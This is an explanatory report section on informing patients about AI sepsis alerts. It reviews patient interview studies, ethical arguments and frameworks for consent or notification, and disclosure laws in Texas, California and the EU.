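Smaller studies, which give people more room to explain, find more varied views. For *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 members of patient councils at nine US hospital sites. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that hospitals should inform all patients about AI averaged 4.48, but agreement that patients should be able to opt out averaged 3.33. They wanted to hear about AI well before any emergency. Nearly all were white and most had degrees, so they may not represent the hospitals' patients.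 In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one man said of his doctor, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." Another wanted to know when AI had influenced the doctor's opinion.

There is little evidence on what patients think of sepsis alerts. Lazzarino, Borek and colleagues (2025), in *The sepsis journey and where digital alerts can help*, interviewed 11 survivors and five relatives in England and found no earlier interview studies on the subject. Only one of the 16 had known that sepsis alerts existed. After the researchers explained the alerts, participants welcomed them and thought the public should know more about them. This doesn't show that they would want a doctor to mention an alert during their own treatment. Participants may also have been more supportive than most patients would be, because the researchers recruited partly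 through sepsis charities and seven participants worked in health care.

In *Parents' Perspectives on the Use and Development of Predictive AI in Neonatology*, Schuitmaker, Reuvers and colleagues (2026) asked 18 Dutch parents whose babies had been in intensive care about a hypothetical sepsis tool. The parents were enthusiastic and expected it to warn earlier than a doctor would. But some feared doctors would believe the software over a parent who sensed something was wrong. Others hoped a prediction would back up worries that doctors might otherwise dismiss.

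### Four arguments for telling patients

The philosopher Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, rejects four arguments for disclosure. He discusses tools that support a clinician's decision, which include sepsis alerts. He asks only whether a clinician who says nothing does something wrong, so telling the patient could still be the better choice.

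One argument for telling patients is that they should be able to choose whether to accept risks of serious harm, and medical software can pose such risks by failing in ways that clinicians don't notice. It may work badly at a new hospital, as Epic's first sepsis model did at Michigan, or for some ethnic groups.

Hatherley replies that a hospital should fix an unreliable tool, give it a smaller role or stop using it. He argues that asking patients to accept the risk moves responsibility away from the hospital, the developer and the regulator. He also sees a double standard, because nobody expects doctors to warn patients about their own unconscious biases. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, agree about responsibility. Their example is a sepsis alert, which neither the patient nor the clinician can usually opt out of. They argue that disclosure does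 not lower the standard of evidence such a tool must meet.

Warning patients about a bad model doesn't make it acceptable. But hospitals have used sepsis models without knowing whether patients benefited, as Oregon's answer to STAT shows, and patients who have never heard of a tool can't ask for its results. Disclosure is a weak safeguard against poor models, but hospitals can test their models as well as disclose them.

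A second argument for disclosure appeals to patients' rights. The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm propose a right to refuse diagnosis or treatment planning that involves AI. They base it on a right to act on reasonable concerns about the future, for example that a few companies will control diagnosis. Patients can't refuse a tool they don't know about, so the right to refuse would require disclosure. Hatherley finds this right far too broad. Patients also have reasonable concerns about managed care, in which insurers influence treatment, but those concerns don't entitle them to care outside that system. The right to refuse AI would also require hospitals to maintain a parallel service without it.

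These are strong objections to a right to refuse, but patients can have a right to know without a right to refuse. Stein's participants strongly favoured being informed but were neutral about opting out. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, which concerns language models, also denies that patients may freely choose which thinking aids a clinician uses. It gives more weight to specific concerns, such as data going to an outside company or a model that nobody has tested on people like the patient. Patients can raise those concerns only if they know about the tool.

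A third argument draws on the legal idea of materiality, under which doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would consider significant when deciding whether to accept treatment. Hatherley discusses the view of Jessica Findley and colleagues that the use of AI is material because knowing about it would probably change many patients' decisions.

Hatherley objects to requiring disclosure because doctors also draw on half-remembered lectures and their last 30 patients without telling patients so. He argues that patients' reactions can't determine what doctors must disclose, since many patients in a homophobic society might refuse a gay doctor, who would still have no duty to disclose their sexuality. He adds that research has found people to be averse to algorithms, but not to doctors who consult them, and that a reasonable patient would not share the aversion to algorithms because it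 is irrational.

Stein et al. dispute the comparison of AI tools to lectures and colleagues. A doctor asks a colleague for advice, whereas an AI tool usually sends its output unasked, prompts an action, gives output that can't be fully explained and may have no proven benefit. These points apply to many sepsis alerts. Hatherley's last objection also assumes that the algorithm is good. A patient could reasonably discount a model that was wrong seven times out of eight. Still, the patient is usually deciding whether to accept antibiotics, and the doctor's findings matter much more to that decision than what prompted the examination.

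The fourth argument is that using software without telling patients undermines their autonomy, because it brings other people's values into decisions that doctor and patient should share. An alert threshold, for example, reflects a judgement about how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing a case, and patients might prefer a different balance. Clinicians may also be unable to explain an opaque model's output.

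Hatherley answers that textbooks contain value judgements too, and that software which only assists leaves doctor and patient free to discuss the options. If a doctor can say only that the AI recommended treatment, disclosure won't help, because the fault is that the doctor relied on it too much. This is largely convincing for sepsis, because the threshold determines when somebody checks the patient, and the doctor can still discuss whether to start antibiotics or wait for a test. But Hatherley says his answer holds only if clinicians know what values the software contains. Hospitals can't assume they do, since many clinicians at Johns Hopkins didn't understand how their system differed from a simple checklist.

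Hatherley worries more broadly that hospitals will use disclosure to avoid responsibility, by treating patients who were told about a tool as having accepted its failures. He gives no example, but a signed form would clearly encourage this, while a notice that asks for no signature and says the hospital remains responsible would not. Secrecy can also protect a hospital, because patients who don't know that a model guided their care have no reason to complain about it. STAT could not find anyone who had learned afterwards that an undisclosed model had guided their care. One participant in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* wanted to be told about AI monitoring mainly so they would know whom to contact if something went wrong.

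### Consent, notification or neither

Hospitals need a rule that staff can apply to dozens of tools, and Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu proposed one in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) reports that they start from the fact that doctors don't usually discuss decision aids, such as automatic heart-trace readers, with patients, even though these aids affect treatment. They then ask how great the risk of physical harm is and whether the patient has a meaningful opportunity to act on the information. Their rule requires consent for tools that score high on both questions, notification for tools that score high on only one, and neither for tools that score low on both.

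According to Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, the risk to patients depends on the tool, how likely its errors are to reach them and how severe the harm could be. Patients can act on being told that a tool was used if they can opt out or change their behaviour in a way that helps them. The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* reports that Mello and her co-authors want hospitals to be open about their use of AI and to involve patients in governing it, even when staff don't need to tell patients at the bedside.

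The framework relies heavily on human oversight, because a tool counts as low-risk if a clinician will probably catch its errors. The Stanford Law School critique notes that Mello and her co-authors themselves list automation bias and lack of time as reasons why clinicians may miss those errors. It also warns that a hospital unable to measure the risk will be tempted to choose "neither", which requires no work.

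For sepsis alerts, a hospital can measure part of this risk. At Johns Hopkins, doctors confirmed many false alerts and dismissed many correct ones, so a hospital cannot assume that its clinicians keep the risk low. The two errors are not equally harmful, since an unnecessary course of antibiotics is usually less dangerous than untreated sepsis.

Shaw, Lorenzini and colleagues (2025) are more permissive in *When and what patients need to know about AI in clinical care*, which draws on interviews and an analysis of Swiss law. They see no ethical or legal duty to tell patients about AI that supports a doctor's decision, though doctors may choose to. They conclude that patients must be able to consent if the AI largely replaces the doctor's judgement, and that patients may have a right to know if their data leave the hospital.

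Two of their examples are relevant to sepsis alerts. Explicit consent is not needed for software that predicts low blood pressure up to ten minutes ahead during surgery, but it is needed for software that predicts a future heart rhythm disorder from a normal heart trace, because the doctor cannot verify that prediction before prescribing long-term treatment. Most sepsis alerts resemble the first example, since a doctor can examine the patient and order tests. An alert that led to antibiotics before any sign of illness would be closer to the second.

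Susannah Rose and Devora Shapiro published a framework in 2024 that considers more factors. *Artificial intelligence in trauma care* lists five: how autonomous the tool is, how far it departs from standard practice, how much it interacts with patients, the clinical risk and the administrative burden of asking. Under the framework, notification is enough for supportive tools with a clinician in charge. But Rose told the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that patients may not need to know if nothing in their care changes. She and Shapiro recommend formal consent if a tool suggests a significant change to the treatment plan. A sepsis alert can suggest such a change while remaining a supportive tool, so the factors can conflict.

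Stein and colleagues add an intermediate level, assent, in which the patient agrees without a full discussion of risks. The right-hand column below shows how each of the four frameworks applies to an alert that a doctor reviews.

| Framework | Main considerations | Likely result for a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Mello and colleagues | Physical risk, and whether the patient can act on the information | Notification, or neither if the hospital can show that the risk is low |
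| Shaw and colleagues | Whether the doctor or the AI decides, and where the data go | Neither, unless data leave the hospital |
| Rose and Shapiro | Autonomy, departure from standard practice, patient contact, risk and burden | Notification |
| Stein and colleagues | Reliability, automation bias and sensitivity of the data | General written notice, or more if staff follow alerts without checking |

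### One patient, four versions

Suppose a 70-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with a fever and new confusion. A sepsis alert appears, and the doctor examines her, concludes that she probably has sepsis and orders antibiotics.

None of the frameworks clearly requires the patient's permission to use the software. As with any treatment, the doctor should still tell the patient or her family why she needs antibiotics, and can mention the alert in the same conversation. For example, the doctor could say this in about ten seconds: "You may have a serious infection. Our software prompted me to check you, and your blood pressure is low. I'd like to start antibiotics now."

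The doctor should be careful about telling the patient that the software "agrees", because an alert that only reflects the doctor's own orders is not a second opinion. Such an alert has also not changed the patient's care, so there is little reason to mention it. Telling the patient matters more if the alert brought the doctor to the bedside hours earlier than usual.

Suppose the doctor dismisses the alert and the patient gets worse. Stein and colleagues argue that a clinician who overrides AI need not tell the patient, because patients expect the clinician to make the final judgement. Not telling her is reasonable at the time, because most dismissals are correct. But some are wrong, so whether or not the doctor mentions the software, they could tell her that sepsis seems unlikely and that she or her family should call a nurse if she becomes more confused or short of breath.

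Once the patient has deteriorated, the argument for not telling her about the alert no longer holds. She or her family will want to know whether anyone could have recognised the sepsis sooner, and leaving out the alert would mislead them. The doctor should say when it appeared, who saw it and why they dismissed it. Explaining this is not an admission of negligence. If the family sues, they will probably learn of the alert anyway, as Mello notes. Cynthia Chauhan, a patient advocate who has heart failure, said in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Dr. AI Will See You Now* that if she learned only afterwards that AI had been used in her care, she would ask why nobody had thought it appropriate to tell her.

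In a third version, the woman asks why the doctor has started treatment. Whether doctors must volunteer the information no longer matters, because she has asked and an evasive answer would deceive her. If the alert prompted the examination, the doctor should say so and then explain what the examination found. If the doctor can give no reason other than the alert, the doctor should examine her again before continuing treatment.

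Mello describes a fictional tool called VitalSign, which checks records every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when the risk of sepsis reaches 25%. It gives no alert for Mr Park, whose illnesses and recent surgery have given him unusual vital signs. By the time his nurse notices he is getting worse, he is severely septic, and he dies. Before VitalSign, nurses had screened every patient at the start of each shift.

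A policy of telling patients about alerts would not have applied to Mr Park, because the software issued no alert for him. His family could have learned only from a general notice that the software existed and sometimes missed patients with sepsis. After his death, an honest account would have to include whether the nurses had stopped their own screening because they relied on the tool.

### At admission, at the bedside or after harm

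| When | What staff could explain | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | That the software exists, who checks it and what it can miss | Covers patients who never get an alert | People may not read it or may be too ill |
| Bedside | What prompted the examination and what the doctor found | Concerns the patient's own treatment | Takes time, and can suggest false certainty |
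| After harm | What the software showed and how staff responded | Helps the family understand what happened | Too late to change the patient's care |

For any notice, Mello recommends covering the fact that the hospital uses an AI tool, what it does, and roughly how it works, including the clinician's role. She would add why the hospital thinks it improves care, how it monitors performance, and any choice the patient has. A notice for a sepsis tool could be short:

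> "We use software that checks patients' records for signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It alerts a nurse or doctor, who decides what to do. It can miss sepsis and often raises false alarms, so please tell us if you feel worse or something seems wrong. You can ask us how well it works."

The request to speak up is the most useful part of the notice, because patients can act on it. The request might also reduce the risk that families feel reassured when no alert appears. The notice should not promise an opt-out if the hospital can't provide one.

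A notice in the admission forms would achieve little. Spector-Bagdady and London point out that patients rarely read these forms and can only accept them or go elsewhere. Stanford Law School's critique draws the same lesson from privacy law, where researchers calculated in 2008 that an average American would need about 30 working days a year to read every privacy policy they encounter. A poster, a leaflet about sepsis symptoms or a sentence from the admitting nurse would be more likely to reach patients. Kenneth Iserson, an emergency physician, told Kusterbeck that consent forms can cover most uses of AI, but only if clinicians are also ready to explain more. Many patients with sepsis arrive confused or unconscious, so the hospital may have to tell a relative instead, or tell the patient later.

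There is less agreement about telling patients at the bedside. In the focus groups of *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, patient advocates and ethicists tended to favour it, while physicians worried that it would overwhelm patients and add to their own work. Sara Gerke, a law professor, takes a middle position in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), recommending "proportionate transparency". She notes that US consent law does not necessarily require disclosure in most cases, although some newer statutes require particular notices.

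Telling patients about every alert would be hard to defend. Most alerts are false, and a nurse who told each flagged patient that software suspected sepsis would frighten several people for every one who had it. It makes more sense to mention the alert when it has changed the patient's treatment or when the patient asks.

### Whether a patient can use the number

A patient who hears about an alert may ask for the software's score, but the raw score would usually mislead them, because scores like those at Duke or from Epic's model do not give the patient's actual chance of sepsis. Patients also have less to compare a score with than doctors do. Only 22% of people who say their doctor has used AI in their care feel they understand well how it was used, according to EMARKETER's *Patients want more say in how healthcare providers use AI*.

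A count of similar patients would be clearer. Using the Johns Hopkins figures, a doctor who had confirmed the alert could say that about half of patients in this position turn out to have sepsis. Other hospitals would need their own figures. This information could matter to a stable patient who has had bad reactions to antibiotics and might prefer to wait an hour for a test. It would matter much less to a patient in shock, whom doctors should treat at once.

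Some patients would not want to be given a number. One of the cancer patients STAT interviewed said that statistics would not change how she confronted her disease. Parents in the Dutch study longed for certainty, but some with medical training feared that predictions would frighten parents who did not understand them. A doctor can ask whether the patient wants a number before giving one.

Uncertainty about the score is even harder to convey. Ravi Parikh, a cancer doctor who developed an algorithm to predict death, told the Petrie-Flom Center that even the message to the oncologist can't fully convey it. The lawyer Nicolas Terry said in the same programme that courts have been reluctant to make doctors disclose specific figures, even about ordinary treatments. Telling patients about the uncertainty could also reduce trust, because some of the English survivors and relatives had felt anxious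 and distrustful when their medical team seemed unsure or divided.

None of these studies tested whether patients make better decisions when they see a sepsis score or a range around it. Until one does, doctors could explain why the estimate is uncertain instead of giving the range. If the estimate is imprecise because there is no lactate result, the patient can understand that the doctor is not yet sure and that a blood test should help. If the software gives no prediction because the patient is unlike those in its training data, the doctor can say that the software is no help in this case and that staff will check on the patient more often.

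## Laws that require telling patients

Ethicists disagree about whether doctors should mention a sepsis alert, but two Texas laws passed in 2025 require telling patients about AI. Together they probably cover sepsis alerts. California's law on AI messages to patients doesn't cover these alerts. The European Union's duties to inform patients probably won't cover most of them either, because of how the EU classifies medical software. None of these laws requires a hospital to tell patients how often its alerts are wrong.

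### The two Texas laws

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* is mainly about electronic health records. One section allows health care practitioners to use AI "for diagnostic purposes", which includes recommending a diagnosis or treatment based on the patient's record. Practitioners must stay within the scope of their licence, review any records the AI creates and tell their patients that they use it. The duty applies to each licensed or certified individual, including nurses, not to the hospital.

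The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (House Bill 149) covers many industries. Its health care provision requires notice to patients when AI is "used in relation to health care service or treatment". The notice must be conspicuous and in plain language, and it can be a link to a web page.

| | SB 1188 | HB 149 |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
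| Who must tell the patient | The individual practitioner | The provider of the service or treatment |
| What they must disclose | That the practitioner uses AI for diagnosis | That the patient "is interacting with" an AI system |
| Deadline | None given | The date of the first service or treatment |
| In an emergency | No special rule | As soon as reasonably possible |
| Maximum or range of fines per violation | $5,000 if negligent, $25,000 if deliberate | $10,000–$12,000 if curable, $80,000–$200,000 if not |

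SB 1188 also allows fines of up to $250,000 for exploiting health information for financial gain, and licensing agencies can suspend or revoke a licence after three violations.

The fines under HB 149 are larger but harder to impose. Patients can't sue under the Act, and the attorney general must give a hospital written notice and 60 days to correct the problem before taking it to court. If the hospital did nothing and each patient it failed to tell counted as a violation, one day's fines would total at least $130,000 at 13 flagged patients a day, the average for each Johns Hopkins hospital.

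The Act gave the attorney general until 1 September 2026 to set up a web page for complaints, though patients who were never told about the software are unlikely to file one.

### Is a sepsis flag a "diagnostic" use?

SB 1188 doesn't define "diagnostic purposes". A hospital could argue that an alert only prompts an examination and that the doctor makes the diagnosis. It could also argue that many models predict future sepsis rather than diagnose a disease the patient has now. The bill as first filed in the Texas Legislature covered AI used for "diagnostic or other purposes". Legislators removed "or other", which suggests that they wanted a narrower duty.

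The argument for including sepsis alerts is stronger. An alert identifies one disease, relies on the patient's record and prompts a clinician to judge whether the patient has it. This is close to a recommendation on a diagnosis, which the law gives as an example, and the law applies even when the practitioner makes the final decision. A general deterioration score is a harder case because it doesn't identify a specific disease.

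The law also doesn't define AI, but HB 149 defines it as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions. Epic's model and Duke's neural network clearly fit this definition, but a fixed rule like the qSOFA score might not. At a Texas hospital with Duke's system, staff might therefore have to tell patients about the red cards, which come from the neural network, but not about the black cards, which come from fixed rules. Patients would hardly see the difference, so a sensible notice would cover both.

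### A patient who isn't "interacting" with anything

HB 149 covers a broad range of AI uses, but the notice it requires doesn't fit many of them. The wording of its health care provision comes from a rule about government agencies whose AI deals directly with the public. So providers must tell patients they are interacting with an AI system, even when the software only reads a record and alerts a nurse.

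Professional readers disagree about when patients must be told. The Texas Medical Association's *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2025) describes the duty as covering care in which the patient "interacts with" AI, which would exclude most sepsis alerts. The National Law Review describes it as a duty to notify patients when using AI tools for treatment, which would include those alerts.

The broader reading seems better because the Act calls for a broad interpretation that promotes transparency about AI's risks, and the narrow reading gives little effect to the words "in relation to". Until a court decides, a hospital risks much less by giving an unnecessary notice than by leaving out a required one. The Texas legislature could fix the wording in its next regular session, which begins in January 2027.

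Federal law could still override the Texas rules. When Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and his office acknowledged that such a ban might block HB 149. The US Senate removed the proposed ban in July 2025. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

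### Software that never raises an alert

Sepsis software never issues an alert for most of the patients it monitors. SB 1188's duty to tell patients applies when a practitioner uses AI, and it is hard to say that a doctor used a score that never appeared. However, the law requires practitioners to tell "the practitioner's patients", so on a strict reading, a doctor who relies on sepsis alerts at all would have to tell everyone in their care, including patients who were never flagged.

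A passive display makes the duty more likely to apply. CONCERN, for example, shows a green icon beside low-risk patients. A doctor who sees the icon and moves on to another patient has used the software, even though it raised no alarm.

HB 149 probably covers silent monitoring of this kind, since software that recalculates a patient's risk every 15 minutes is used "in relation to" that patient's care. The duty to tell patients would therefore extend to those like the fictional Mr Park, who never set off an alert.

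Silent testing is different because the scores can't affect anyone's care. HB 149 also rules out fines for a system that nobody has deployed, though it doesn't define deployment.

### Whether a notice at admission is enough

A notice at admission fits HB 149's deadline. Sepsis software usually starts scoring patients soon after they arrive, so a hospital that told a patient only after an alert on the fourth day would probably be three days late. The bill as first filed in the Texas Legislature would have let hospitals disclose AI through "entry waiver forms". The final Act omits that provision but doesn't forbid using such forms. A separate sheet or a prominent box on a form could be conspicuous enough to meet the requirement, but a sentence deep in the admission paperwork probably wouldn't be.

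SB 1188 is less strict about the form of the notice. According to the National Law Review, it doesn't specify what the notice must contain or whether it must be written. A hospital's general notice would probably be enough if it made clear that doctors and nurses use AI to help detect sepsis. But the duty falls on the individual practitioner, so a doctor could be in breach if the hospital forgot to hand out the notice.

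If a woman arrives in septic shock and too confused to read, HB 149 lets staff treat her first and inform her or her personal representative as soon as reasonably possible. The Act doesn't define an emergency, but septic shock would surely qualify. SB 1188 has no emergency exception, but it also sets no deadline for telling patients, so it is unlikely to require staff to discuss software with her before giving antibiotics.

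### California: messages to patients, not alerts to staff

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. The message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email, stay visible throughout an online chat, and be spoken at the start and end of an audio message.

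A sepsis alert falls outside this law mainly because it goes to staff. The law also concerns AI that generates content such as text or images, while most sepsis models produce a risk score. COMPOSER-LLM, the San Diego system that reads doctors' notes, uses generative AI, but its alert to a nurse would still not be a communication with the patient. The law would apply if the hospital used a language model to send the patient a text message about the alert.

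Even then, the hospital could leave out the disclaimer if a licensed professional had read and reviewed the message. California accepts human review instead of telling the patient, while SB 1188 in Texas requires practitioners both to review AI-created records and to disclose their use of AI. The Texas approach is safer where reviewers miss errors, as the Johns Hopkins doctors often did with sepsis alerts.

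California legislators tried to regulate staff alerts more directly in 2026 with another bill, AB 2575, which two labour organisations sponsored. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the April version required written notice to staff who use or see the output of clinical decision support, and banned employers from retaliating against staff solely for overriding or relying on that output. This would have protected a California nurse who refused an order as Adam Hart did in Nevada, at least if the employer treated the refusal as an override of the alert. It would not have required notice to patients. GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), a bill-tracking page, lists the bill as vetoed.

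The National Law Review compares Utah's disclosure law for regulated occupations, including health care, to the Texas duty. But Utah's law concerns generative AI that a client deals with directly, so it probably doesn't apply to sepsis alerts either.

### The EU's duties and the gap for medical devices

Two duties in the EU's AI Act sound as if they should cover sepsis alerts. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an organisation must tell people when it uses certain high-risk systems to make, or help make, decisions about them. According to the Commission's *Article 86* page, anyone significantly affected by a decision based on such a system has a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if they believe the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

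Both duties apply only to systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. Most sepsis alerts will probably be high-risk because they are medical devices that need outside assessment, not because Annex III lists them. The Act's rules on human oversight could therefore apply to an alert on an ordinary ward without these articles requiring the hospital to tell patients about it.

Emergency departments may be an exception, because Annex III includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". A sepsis tool that helps decide whom staff see first might qualify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that prioritises emergency patients without assessing or diagnosing them. A sepsis model differs from that example because it predicts a particular disease.

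The draft, which isn't binding, is unclear about triage tools that are also medical devices. One passage uses the Annex III route only if the medical device route doesn't apply, which would probably exclude these tools from both duties. But the law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) concludes that both routes apply at once, so hospitals would have to tell patients. The Act's wording favours that conclusion, because Annex III lists triage systems without excluding medical devices.

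| Tool | Likely reason it is high-risk | Duty to tell and explain |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert on a ward | Medical device | No |
| Sepsis tool that also sets the order of emergency patients | Medical device, and possibly Annex III | Disputed |
| Software that orders the queue without assessing patients | Annex III | Yes |

The disclosure requirement doesn't fit the stakes well, because a hospital would have to tell patients about software that only arranges the queue but might not have to mention software that looks for a deadly disease.

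Having a doctor make the decision doesn't exempt a hospital from the Annex III duties. The European Commission explains in the draft that human involvement doesn't change whether a use is on the Annex III list. Software that does only preparatory work can be exempt from high-risk status, but not if it profiles people. A sepsis score probably does profile patients, because the EU's definition of profiling includes predicting a person's health.

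The gap remains after the 2026 amendments. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the triage entry is unchanged. The amendments allow the Commission to limit some duties for medical devices, including human oversight, where device law protects people equally well, but they don't allow it to limit Articles 26 or 86. The Article 26 duty to inform people is due to start in December 2027.

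Article 86 would be most useful to a patient placed too low in the queue by a triage tool. The patient could ask why they had waited, and the hospital would have to explain the software's part in that decision. But patients have to know about the software before they can ask, so the right depends heavily on the notice under Article 26.

### What the notices leave out

A patient would benefit from knowing that the hospital uses a sepsis prediction tool, how often it is wrong, and that a clinician decides what to do. The table compares these three points with what each law requires for a sepsis alert.

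| Law | That a tool is used | How often it is wrong | That a clinician decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 1188 | Yes, if the use is diagnostic | No | No |
| Texas HB 149 | Probably, in the form of "interacting" with AI | No | No |
| California AB 3030 | No | No | No |
| EU Article 26 | Only if the tool is in Annex III | No | No |
| EU Article 86 | Only on request, for tools in Annex III | No | Partly, by explaining the system's role |

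HB 149 allows the Texas attorney general to respond to a complaint by demanding a system's performance measures and known limitations. The state could therefore find out how many of a hospital's alerts are false, but the Act gives patients no right to the same figures.

The minimum notice could even mislead patients. A hospital might try to comply with HB 149 by handing out a card that reads "You are interacting with an artificial intelligence system," and a patient could reasonably conclude that a chatbot was treating them. The patient also wouldn't learn from the card that the software can miss sepsis, or that they should call a nurse if they feel worse.

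The short admission notice suggested earlier would be more accurate, and would probably satisfy both Texas laws if it said "AI software" instead of "software". Neither law stops the hospital from adding its own results, for example that about one in five patients flagged there has sepsis.
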